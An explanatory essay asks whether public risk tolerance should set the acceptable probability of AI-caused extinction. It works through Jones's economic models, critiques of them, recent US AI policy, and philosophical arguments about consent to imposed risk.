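# Should the public's tolerance for risk set how much AI extinction risk is acceptable?

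## What it would mean for the public to set the limit

Advanced AI could bring large gains, including faster economic growth, better medicine and scientific knowledge that people might otherwise never reach. Many researchers also think it carries some chance of killing everyone, for instance because people build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. *Extinction risk* here means the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, over a stated period or from a stated decision. Given the benefits, almost everyone would go ahead if that probability were one in a trillion trillion, but not if it were close to one. An *acceptable-risk limit* is a probability between these extremes above which a policy forbids or stops an AI activity. One proposal is to let the public set this limit by asking people how much risk they would take, combining their answers and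 writing the result into policy.

The simplest form of the idea concerns a single person. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. (An existential catastrophe is extinction or permanent ruin of comparable gravity.) Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or one chance in fifty.

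A Faust parameter is one kind of *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of a bad outcome that a person would accept in return for a stated benefit. A tolerance is incomplete without the benefit, because someone might accept a 2% risk to learn everything there is to know but refuse a far smaller one for better office software. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), restates Aaronson's 2% as the extinction probability below which Aaronson would see no good enough reason to halt AI development, and counts the hope that AI might save humanity from other threats as part of the benefit. That is a different bargain from the one in the original post.

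Häggström imagines you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest family members when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would decline. But Häggström would not object if the risk were 10<sup>-30</sup>, since crossing any street is more dangerous than that. The acceptable limit lies somewhere between these two risks, but it is hard to place. At a risk of one in a million, a product that might kill all eight billion people alive would kill 8,000 on average, which seems like far too many. Häggström gives this calculation serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle very small probabilities of very large losses.

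AI differs from the taxi ride in three ways that matter for who should choose. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the release of a new AI model. The possible gains and losses from AI are also far larger. Finally, the driver asked the passenger to accept the risk, but AI developers have not asked the public.

### How large the risk is, and how large a risk is acceptable

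After Aaronson published the 2% figure, some readers took it for a forecast. The post that followed, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, clarified that 2% was the probability Aaronson would accept, not the probability Aaronson expected. The same post then gave an actual forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction. Using the same number for both probably added to the confusion.

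Aaronson added that the forecast depends heavily on the wording. He gave a much higher probability than 2% for an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century, including nuclear war and climate change, and said AI would probably be involved somehow, since it will be involved in everything. An extinction risk therefore needs a stated period or decision before anyone can compare it with a limit.

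The size of the risk is a question of fact, though it is hard to establish and experts disagree about it widely, while how much risk to accept is a question of value. People with the same tolerance can therefore want opposite policies if they estimate the risk differently. One reader who commented on Aaronson's first post thought that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI doom below 30%, and so found it inconsistent to hold a tolerance of 2% and want to continue. Häggström also puts the present risk in double-digit percentages. Both could accept Aaronson's 2% limit and still reject Aaronson's conclusion. Conversely, people who agree that the risk is 1% may disagree about whether to take it, and further research on AI systems would not resolve that disagreement.

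Safety regulators in other industries routinely distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding how much of it is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the level of estimated risk that is acceptable. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate how often such a failure will happen, but engineering alone can't establish that one in a billion is the right limit. Whoever sets the limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

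Koessler and colleagues also judge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they recommend that thresholds inform decisions about AI without determining them. Even if a survey measured the public's tolerance for risk perfectly, we would still need a reliable estimate of AI risk to tell whether it exceeded that tolerance.

Ordinary opinion polls do not separate how large people think the risk is from how much risk they would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A concerned respondent may think the risk is large, or may think it is small but still unacceptable, so the result measures neither people's estimate of the risk nor their tolerance for it.

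### From what people want to a number in a model

Economists have two main ways of finding out what people want. They can ask people, which gives a *stated preference*, or infer it from what people choose and pay, which gives a *revealed preference*. For example, suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they use such figures to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

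Revealed preferences have the advantage that the workers had something to lose by choosing badly, at least if they knew the danger, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. But individuals don't buy and sell extinction risk in any market, so anyone who wants a revealed figure for it has to extrapolate from small private dangers to an event that would also kill the person's children and wipe out their country and species. Researchers can ask about extinction risk directly in a survey, but the answers are hypothetical and concern something no respondent has experienced. Aaronson's 0.02 is one person's stated preference.

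What happens to such a number once it enters a policy calculation? Take the barest possible model. Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *G* the value gained if AI goes well, and *L* the value lost if everyone dies. Going ahead has a positive expected value when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

and the two sides are equal at the break-even risk

*p*\* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Someone who reasons this way and has a break-even risk of 2% considers the loss 49 times as bad as the gain is good. At 1% the ratio is 99, and at one in a million it is almost a million.

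The probability *p* is a factual input, but the ratio of *L* to *G* is at least partly a *normative input*, a number that expresses what ought to count and how much. The ratio depends on how much it matters to make rich people richer, how bad it is for people now alive to die, and whether people who would never be born count at all. The economist Charles Jones's models of growth and extinction risk are far more elaborate than this one, but they also require such judgements to produce an answer.

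If a survey finds that the median respondent would accept a 1% risk, that is a fact about the respondents. Using it to decide what policy should allow requires a further premise, that what people would accept ought to govern policy. Even in a democracy, that premise isn't always obvious. If a national survey found that most people would tolerate a dangerous factory in a town where few of them live, hardly anyone would think the survey had settled the matter. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether the premise holds for a risk that falls on everyone at once.

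### What the public's answer could do

If a trustworthy survey existed, its result could be used in several ways, and people who say that the public should decide do not always make clear which they mean. The survey result could *fix the limit* by itself. It could act as a *veto*, where officials or experts set their own limit and a project must meet both. Or it could be *one piece of evidence among several*, which a regulator must consider but may find outweighed by the rest.

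Suppose the public would tolerate a risk of 0.1%, a regulator's own analysis supports a limit of 1%, and the best estimate of a project's risk is 0.5%. The project stops if public tolerance sets the limit or if the public has a veto. If the survey is only evidence, the regulator may lower its 1% limit or explain why it won't, and the project could go ahead or stop.

If the limits were reversed, so that the public would tolerate a 1% risk and the regulator only 0.1%, a public that set the limit could let a project with a risk between the two go ahead over the regulator's objection. A public with only a veto could not, because a veto can only stop projects and the regulator's stricter limit would still apply. The choice between these two roles therefore matters only when the public is more tolerant of risk than the regulator. People who favour public control because they expect the public to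 be cautious may never have considered which role they support.

Using public views as evidence has a precedent in nuclear safety. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 work as an example of public consultation in setting risk thresholds. They want companies to start experimenting with thresholds for AI now, but they think regulators are the most legitimate actors to eventually define them.

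### Who decides at present

A few people made a decision for everyone when they went ahead with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström observes that those in charge did not know, as physicists do now, that ignition was impossible.

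The companies that build the most capable AI systems mainly decide how much risk to run, though in the United States, home to most of the leading ones, the federal government has begun to play a part. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a committee of its board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Both articles describe controls and audits, but neither mentions a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

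State law also leaves the initial decisions about managing risk to the companies. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

The federal government has nonetheless intervened in particular releases. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public temporarily lost access to them. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration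 cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a think tank critical of the administration, describes these events as de facto licensing. The public cannot see the standard, because officials finalized the framework in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models the framework covers.

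AI companies now choose largely by themselves how much danger to accept, but this may change soon. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December that the White House had given developers until the end of the month to hire external auditors, and that members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. A regulator with that power would need some view of how much danger is too much.

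### Where the positions part

One position is that people's own preferences should set the limit, because the public would bear the risk and share in the gains, and nobody has a better claim to weigh one against the other. Others object that imposing a risk of death on everyone requires the consent of the people exposed to it, which a survey average does not provide. This view makes the public's role closer to a veto, and its proponents must explain whose refusal counts and how anyone could express it. A third group would set the limit by expert judgment or ethical argument and treat the public's stated tolerance as evidence at most.

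These positions differ on whether people's answers about extinction measure anything stable, and whether the answer of someone who has never thought about AI should count as much as any other. They also differ on how to combine millions of different tolerances into one limit, and on who speaks for people not yet born. Finally, they differ on whether a policy model can use survey answers directly, or only after someone has made the ethical judgements that the survey was supposed to supply.

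## The case for using people's own preferences

Welfare economists, who study whether policies leave people better or worse off, usually assume that people are the best judges of what is good for them, including which dangers to accept. Someone who takes a riskier job for higher pay has weighed the money against the danger, knowing their own debts, children, health and plans better than any official does. If that person understood the odds, an economist will normally treat the choice as evidence of what the risk was worth to them, and won't overrule it because other people would have chosen differently. Economists call this consumer sovereignty. Applied to AI, it means that the limit on acceptable risk should follow from how people themselves trade their safety against the benefits, even if AI developers or moral philosophers would choose differently.

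An argument from democracy leads to the same conclusion. Its supporters can leave the estimate of the risk entirely to experts, but they want the public to decide how much risk a benefit is worth, such as whether a doubled income justifies a 1% chance of death. On that question, bus drivers have as much to lose as engineers and, in a democracy, as many votes. Supporters see no better judge than the public, since an expert who decided would be substituting a personal value judgement for everyone else's.

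Whose risk tolerance is used could matter a great deal. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, the growth economist Charles Jones worried that the entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance" and so may be more willing to take risks. Jones also suggested that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person. Consumer sovereignty therefore doesn't always favour caution, and a survey of the whole world might support a higher limit than a survey of Americans.

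### How governments already price safety

Governments have priced safety in a similar way for decades. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires an economic analysis of health and safety regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* describes how agencies often estimate the number of deaths a rule would prevent and multiply that by the value of a statistical life. That value comes from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains, so no official has to decide what a life is worth.

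The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, puts a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones uses a round $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1% chance of death, one will die on average, so preventing that death is worth $100,000 per person. US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so by this reckoning avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's income.

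This arithmetic stretches the evidence. According to the EPA's guidelines (2024), the policies the agency values this way make marginal changes in relatively small risks. At $10 million per statistical life, a person would pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death. That doesn't mean the same person would pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times as large, and many people couldn't. People may also value avoiding a danger to themselves differently from avoiding a danger to everyone. The EPA's science advisers accept this, but they thought the evidence was too thin to adjust for it and recommended that the agency pool both kinds of estimate.

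Regulators also don't always follow this practice. In January 2026, GBH (2026) carried a report that the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, but still counted the costs to industry in dollars. The agency had earlier estimated that cleaner air prevented more than 230,000 deaths a year from fine particles. Jeffrey Holmstead, a lawyer who once ran the agency's air office, told the reporters that the law requires the EPA to consider costs and benefits but not to weigh them in any particular way. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Newsday that abandoning it would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. The precedent shows that a government can base policy on people's own valuations of risk,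 but an American administration can legally stop doing so.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones took this regulatory price of safety and asked what it implies for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, starts with a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of AI raises consumption per person by a rate *g* but also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After *T* years, the chance that humanity is still alive is exp(−δ*T*). If it is, people stop the AI and enjoy the higher level of consumption, *c*, from then on. Society chooses *T* to maximise

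exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best *T*.

Now consider one more year of AI. With probability δ, society loses *u*(*c*). In return, consumption rises by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit of consumption is worth *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility. Society should stop when the expected loss has grown as large as the gain:

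δ × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*).

Rearranged, this becomes

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates its current level from the value of a statistical life, which is the only place the public's own choices enter the model. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and a life valued at $10 million, each remaining year is worth about $250,000. Average annual consumption in the paper is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

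Jones supposes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, at an extinction risk of 1% a year, though he describes the risk figures as "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, *g*/δ, is then 10, so society should run AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten.

How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones uses the standard formula

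*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

with a logarithm in place of the second term when γ = 1. The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that the value of a year of life starts at six for every γ. If present consumption counts as 1, the three cases work out as follows.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold (ln *c* = 4). At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%.

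With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57% above its present level. Society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4.4% risk of extinction.

With γ = 3, the value is 6.5*c*² − 0.5. Consumption rises by 27%, the AI runs for 2.4 years, and the risk is 2.4%. Jones's table rounds this risk to 2% and the previous one to 4%.

The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a year of life at present American consumption has a utility of 6, and greater wealth can't raise it above 7. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. A society that already has most of what money can provide has little reason to gamble for more. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

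The 33% is the total risk that society would have run by the time it stops, not the most risk that people with logarithmic utility would ever accept. If AI raised consumption 55-fold all at once, utility would go from 6 to 10. The gain would be 4 and the possible loss 6, so the break-even risk would be 40%. The 33% is also very sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. At 1.5% a year instead of 1%, society would stop after less than seven years, with a total risk of about 9.5%. At 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, whatever the curvature.

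### Richer or longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk taken when society adopts AI. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year permanently, compared with 2% without AI. Jones discounts future utility at an effective rate of 2% a year, which includes the ordinary death rate of 1%.

With γ = 2 again, utility at its ceiling of 7 every year forever has a discounted value of 7/0.02 = 350. Growth at 2% gives 325, because people take a long time to get near the ceiling, and growth at 10% gives 341.7. Society should accept the gamble if its chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. That raises the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

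Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halved the death rate, to 0.5% a year, the effective discount rate would fall to 1.5%. The value of the future would rise to 458, and the acceptable risk to 29%. This is because the ceiling on utility applies to each year of life, so extra years still add value.

| Curvature γ | First model, 1% risk a year | Single gamble, 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
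|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the single gamble) | 33% | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first two columns of risks are similar, which makes the results look more robust than they are. Of the two, only the first depends on the made-up yearly risk of 1%.

Jones also tried giving the future more weight by discounting it less. With infinite consumption and unchanged lifespans, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%. With so little discounting, halving the death rate makes the future almost infinitely valuable if AI doesn't cause extinction, while the value of a future without AI stays modest. Jones checked that this result did not depend on a growing population. If a fixed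 number of people are born each year and their lives double in length, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

I doubt many people would.

The model can't be used to check this, but a survey could be. Jones himself cautioned in the SIEPR article that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive.

### How much to spend on safety

In a second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same price of safety to a different decision. He assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could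 be worthwhile. He concedes that the comparison has many limitations and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount for Covid.

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct argument. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year to remove it. But spending may not remove the risk, so Jones's model also accounts for how effective the spending is. In the model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal that effectiveness times the size of the risk times the number of years of consumption a life is worth. With cautious values for each, this is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The 0.01 means that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size, and 180 is the $10 million value of a life divided by annual consumption of $56,000.

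For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years, half of which no amount of spending could remove. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%.

These results exclude future generations, so on Jones's figures, even people who cared only about their own survival would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. Critics often assume that only people with unusual views about the distant future would do so. When Jones counts a future population no larger than the present one, the best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

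None of the inputs is certain, so Jones ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the rest. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% without counting future generations and 18.4% when counting them. But in a third of the runs that left out future generations, the best amount was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. If the initial risk were 0.1% and everything else stayed at its central value, it would be best to spend nothing. In slides on the paper from August 2025, Jones made the more modest claim that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

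### Whether the price of safety carries over to extinction

In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but doubts that Jones's benchmarks show what people would pay to prevent extinction. She points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government could give its own citizens the first vaccines. But a country that prevents human extinction also protects everyone else, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

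Chevalier therefore looked for a case closer to extinction and chose defence against asteroids. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and NASA showed in 2022 that it could deflect a smaller one. Chevalier generously estimates US spending at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk, which lowers the probability that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million Americans, this avoids roughly 4,080 expected deaths, at a cost of about $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. By this measure, the US values protection from asteroids at about a tenth of what its regulators pay for ordinary safety.

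This is a revealed preference about extinction, or close to one, but it is Congress's, and the public may not share it. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans gave asteroid defence the highest priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier leaves two explanations open. People may mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's figures overstate what they would pay. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether spending is adequate when the probabilities are so small. The second explanation would also make surveys less reliable, because people who can't make sense of a one in 700,000 risk in a budget won't find it easier in a questionnaire.

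Danial Lashkari, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticizes the curvature, γ, that Jones assumes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Lashkari notes that economists can estimate γ from how the value of a statistical life changes with income. In studies of this relationship, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about 0.5–1%. In Jones's framework, γ equals that number minus one-sixth, or only about 0.3–0.8, whereas all of Jones's main cases assume 1 or more.

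With γ = 0.5, the value of a year of life in Jones's first model falls relative to consumption as people get richer, from six towards two. It never reaches ten, the level at which society would have a reason to stop the AI, so extinction eventually becomes certain. Jones reports in the 2023 paper that with γ at 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones calls this "unappealing" and consistent with economists' usual focus on higher values. That reaction is sensible, but it is a judgement about which answers are acceptable. Someone who picks γ partly to avoid a repugnant result is no longer deriving the limit from people's choices.

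Even a well-measured γ might not hold in a world transformed by AI. In his slides, Jones explains the ceiling on utility by saying "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". But AI might create goods that nobody can buy today. People usually become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer, and the economist Philip Trammell noted in an Epoch AI podcast that new goods can reverse this pattern.

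Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Jones assumes in his models that it is, though he expects many people to disagree. Because nobody knows the probability of extinction, Lashkari suggests that society might do better to plan for the highest plausible probability than for a best guess.

### Standing still is also a gamble

In Jones's models, a society that turns AI down either keeps growing at its ordinary rate or stays as it is, with no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute the assumption that this society faces no risk. Humanity already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. If these carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and technology stops where it is, the chance of surviving the next thousand years is about 37%, and eventual extinction is certain. Faster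 progress could bring better vaccines and other protections sooner. It would also make people richer, and so willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under these conditions, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, and getting through the high-risk period faster can improve humanity's chances of survival.

The argument is weaker for AI than it first appears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. If the danger comes from development, as in Jones's models, stopping completely is safest. They also assume that governments respond to risk as well as they can, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of going faster. They do not argue against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation. In a later version, from December 2025,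 they nevertheless conclude that the growth rate that minimises extinction risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Anyone setting a limit on AI risk also needs to estimate the extinction risk without AI. If that risk is 0.1% a year, waiting ten more years would add about one percentage point, which is large compared with the 1.9% or 4.9% in Jones's table. People who accept a gamble with AI may do so because they think the world is dangerous without it.

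### What people's choices leave open

The public's own choices determine little in these models. Jones uses them to estimate that a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, and he keeps that figure for every value of γ. A society whose members all demand the same pay for dangerous work as Americans do could therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 33% or only 2.4%, depending on γ. People's choices about small private risks show how they trade money for safety in circumstances close to their present ones, but very little about how they would weigh a 55-fold rise in income, or a life of 200 years, against the end of humanity.

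Economists fill that gap with an assumed curve, and anyone who believes in consumer sovereignty has good reason to be dissatisfied with it. The obvious remedy is to ask people about extinction directly. They could then count whatever matters to them, including their children and the survival of their country, without turning it into a wage premium. An analyst could even infer the curvature from their answers. But the question would have to describe in some detail the benefits people would get in exchange for the risk. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI halves the death rate, so two people with identical preferences could give very different answers if only one of them expected AI to cure cancer.

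## The case that a risk like this needs consent

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from people who could have refused the risk. A worker who thinks $1,000 a year is too little for a one in 10,000 chance of dying can take another job, and the danger then falls only on those who accepted it. Nobody can avoid extinction risk in this way. Suppose nine people in ten would accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for what AI might bring, and the tenth would accept none. The mean tolerance is 4.5% and the median is 5%, so either figure would allow a project with a 4% risk. The tenth person would then face a 4% chance of death that they had refused. People who think the risk needs consent object that an average, however accurately measured, is no substitute for that person's permission.

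The taxi driver in Häggström's example asks before jumping the bridge, but when Häggström wrote, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the people whose lives it might endanger. In *Crossed Wires*, his Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris added that the heads of the top AI laboratories see a 20% chance that everyone dies and are willing to take the bet.

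That figure is Harris's account of what they believe. But the objection doesn't depend on it, since people who were never asked could also object to a 2% risk. How small would the risk have to be before the objection no longer applied?

### Whether a small risk violates a right

Most people think they have a right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two answers. If any increase in the chance of death counts, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Setting a minimum probability would permit driving, but Nozick saw that it fits badly with the rest of a theory of rights. People who believe in rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and if the harm has no minimum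 size, it is hard to explain why the probability should have one.

Judith Thomson imagined turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She held that turning on the stove was permissible but that she ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that both can't be true, because turning on the stove was how she caused the death. If Thomson is right, people may take small risks with others' lives and still be answerable if the harm occurs. Her view offers AI developers and everyone else little reassurance about extinction risk, because nobody would be left for the developers to answer to.

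David McCarthy defended a right against being put at risk, which someone can violate without causing harm. This right suits extinction better than a right against harm alone, because people can assert it while they are still alive. But it could also forbid ordinary life. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to this objection. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other lets good reasons override the right but requires compensation when they do. The article finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can justify a particular threshold.

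That conclusion is a smaller problem for the argument about AI than for a general theory of risk. Drivers in the United States kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly one person in 50,000. Someone who puts up with that danger but objects to a 1% risk from AI is objecting to a risk 500 times as large. They can think 1% is above the threshold without knowing exactly where the threshold lies, but if developers brought the risk down to one in 100,000, they would need to know.

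The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that people must often override the right not to be put at risk, and asks what would justify this to the person at risk. His *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) argues against the usual practice of adding up everyone's risks and benefits and approving a project if the total is favourable. Even when only deaths count, this method favours giving one person a 90% chance of death over giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, because the first option kills 0.9 people on average and the second kills one. Many people would rather share the danger. Medical ethics sets a stricter standard for clinical trials, where the benefits to each patient should outweigh the risks to that patient.

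### If everyone has a veto

Medicine also requires informed consent. A doctor explains the treatment and its dangers, and the patient can refuse. The refusal affects only that patient, so other people can still have the treatment.

If the developers of a project that puts everyone at risk together explained the danger to eight billion people, and one in a million refused, 8,000 people would have refused. The developers couldn't leave those people out, because extinction would include them, so the rule would require them to abandon the project. Even one refusal would be enough. The same rule would stop a new airport or a large dam, since some people living nearby always object. Häggström, following a 2006 paper by Hansson, concludes that giving each person a veto would amount to banning projects that affect many people, and would end the technological progress that has made much of the world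 rich.

If the project can instead go ahead despite some refusals, the people who refused cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for this arrangement. Häggström agrees that the medical idea doesn't fit engineering projects on this scale. The closest example he finds in the literature is geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, which would also affect virtually everyone.

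Giving individuals a veto only over projects that might kill everyone would let airports and dams go ahead. But the rule would still need a threshold, because almost anything has some chance of starting a catastrophe. Häggström notes that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. One person could also veto a project that made everyone safer overall, such as deflecting an asteroid by a method with a small chance of making things worse. That veto would leave everyone else exposed to the asteroid without their consent.

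### Substitutes for individual consent

Using an AI product is weak evidence that someone consents to the risk of extinction. In most markets, customers decide for themselves whether a product is worth its price, so a company can reasonably treat a purchase as agreement. But a person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has agreed to a service, and may never have heard that its makers think the technology could kill everyone. Refusing the service wouldn't reduce the danger either, because extinction would also kill people who have never touched a computer. In 1748 David Hume raised a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority, although he would have to leap into the sea to leave. People exposed to the risk of extinction have even less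 choice, because they have nowhere to go to avoid it.

Hypothetical consent is more promising, because it doesn't require anyone to have done anything. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients in an emergency because they can't ask them and assume they would agree, but most of the people at risk from AI are adults who could answer. Philosophers have imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they know what position they will have in it. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rules with the highest expected utility. Applied to AI, that would lead to a calculation like Jones's, with an acceptable risk of 4.9% in one of the main cases. John Rawls thought they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible. It isn't clear that people choosing this way would turn AI down, since a world without it also contains people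 who die young and in misery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this device helps with actual risks, which are quite unlike ignorance of one's own place in society. And if the tenth person says no, a proof that they would have said yes under imaginary conditions may give them a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't turn their refusal into consent.

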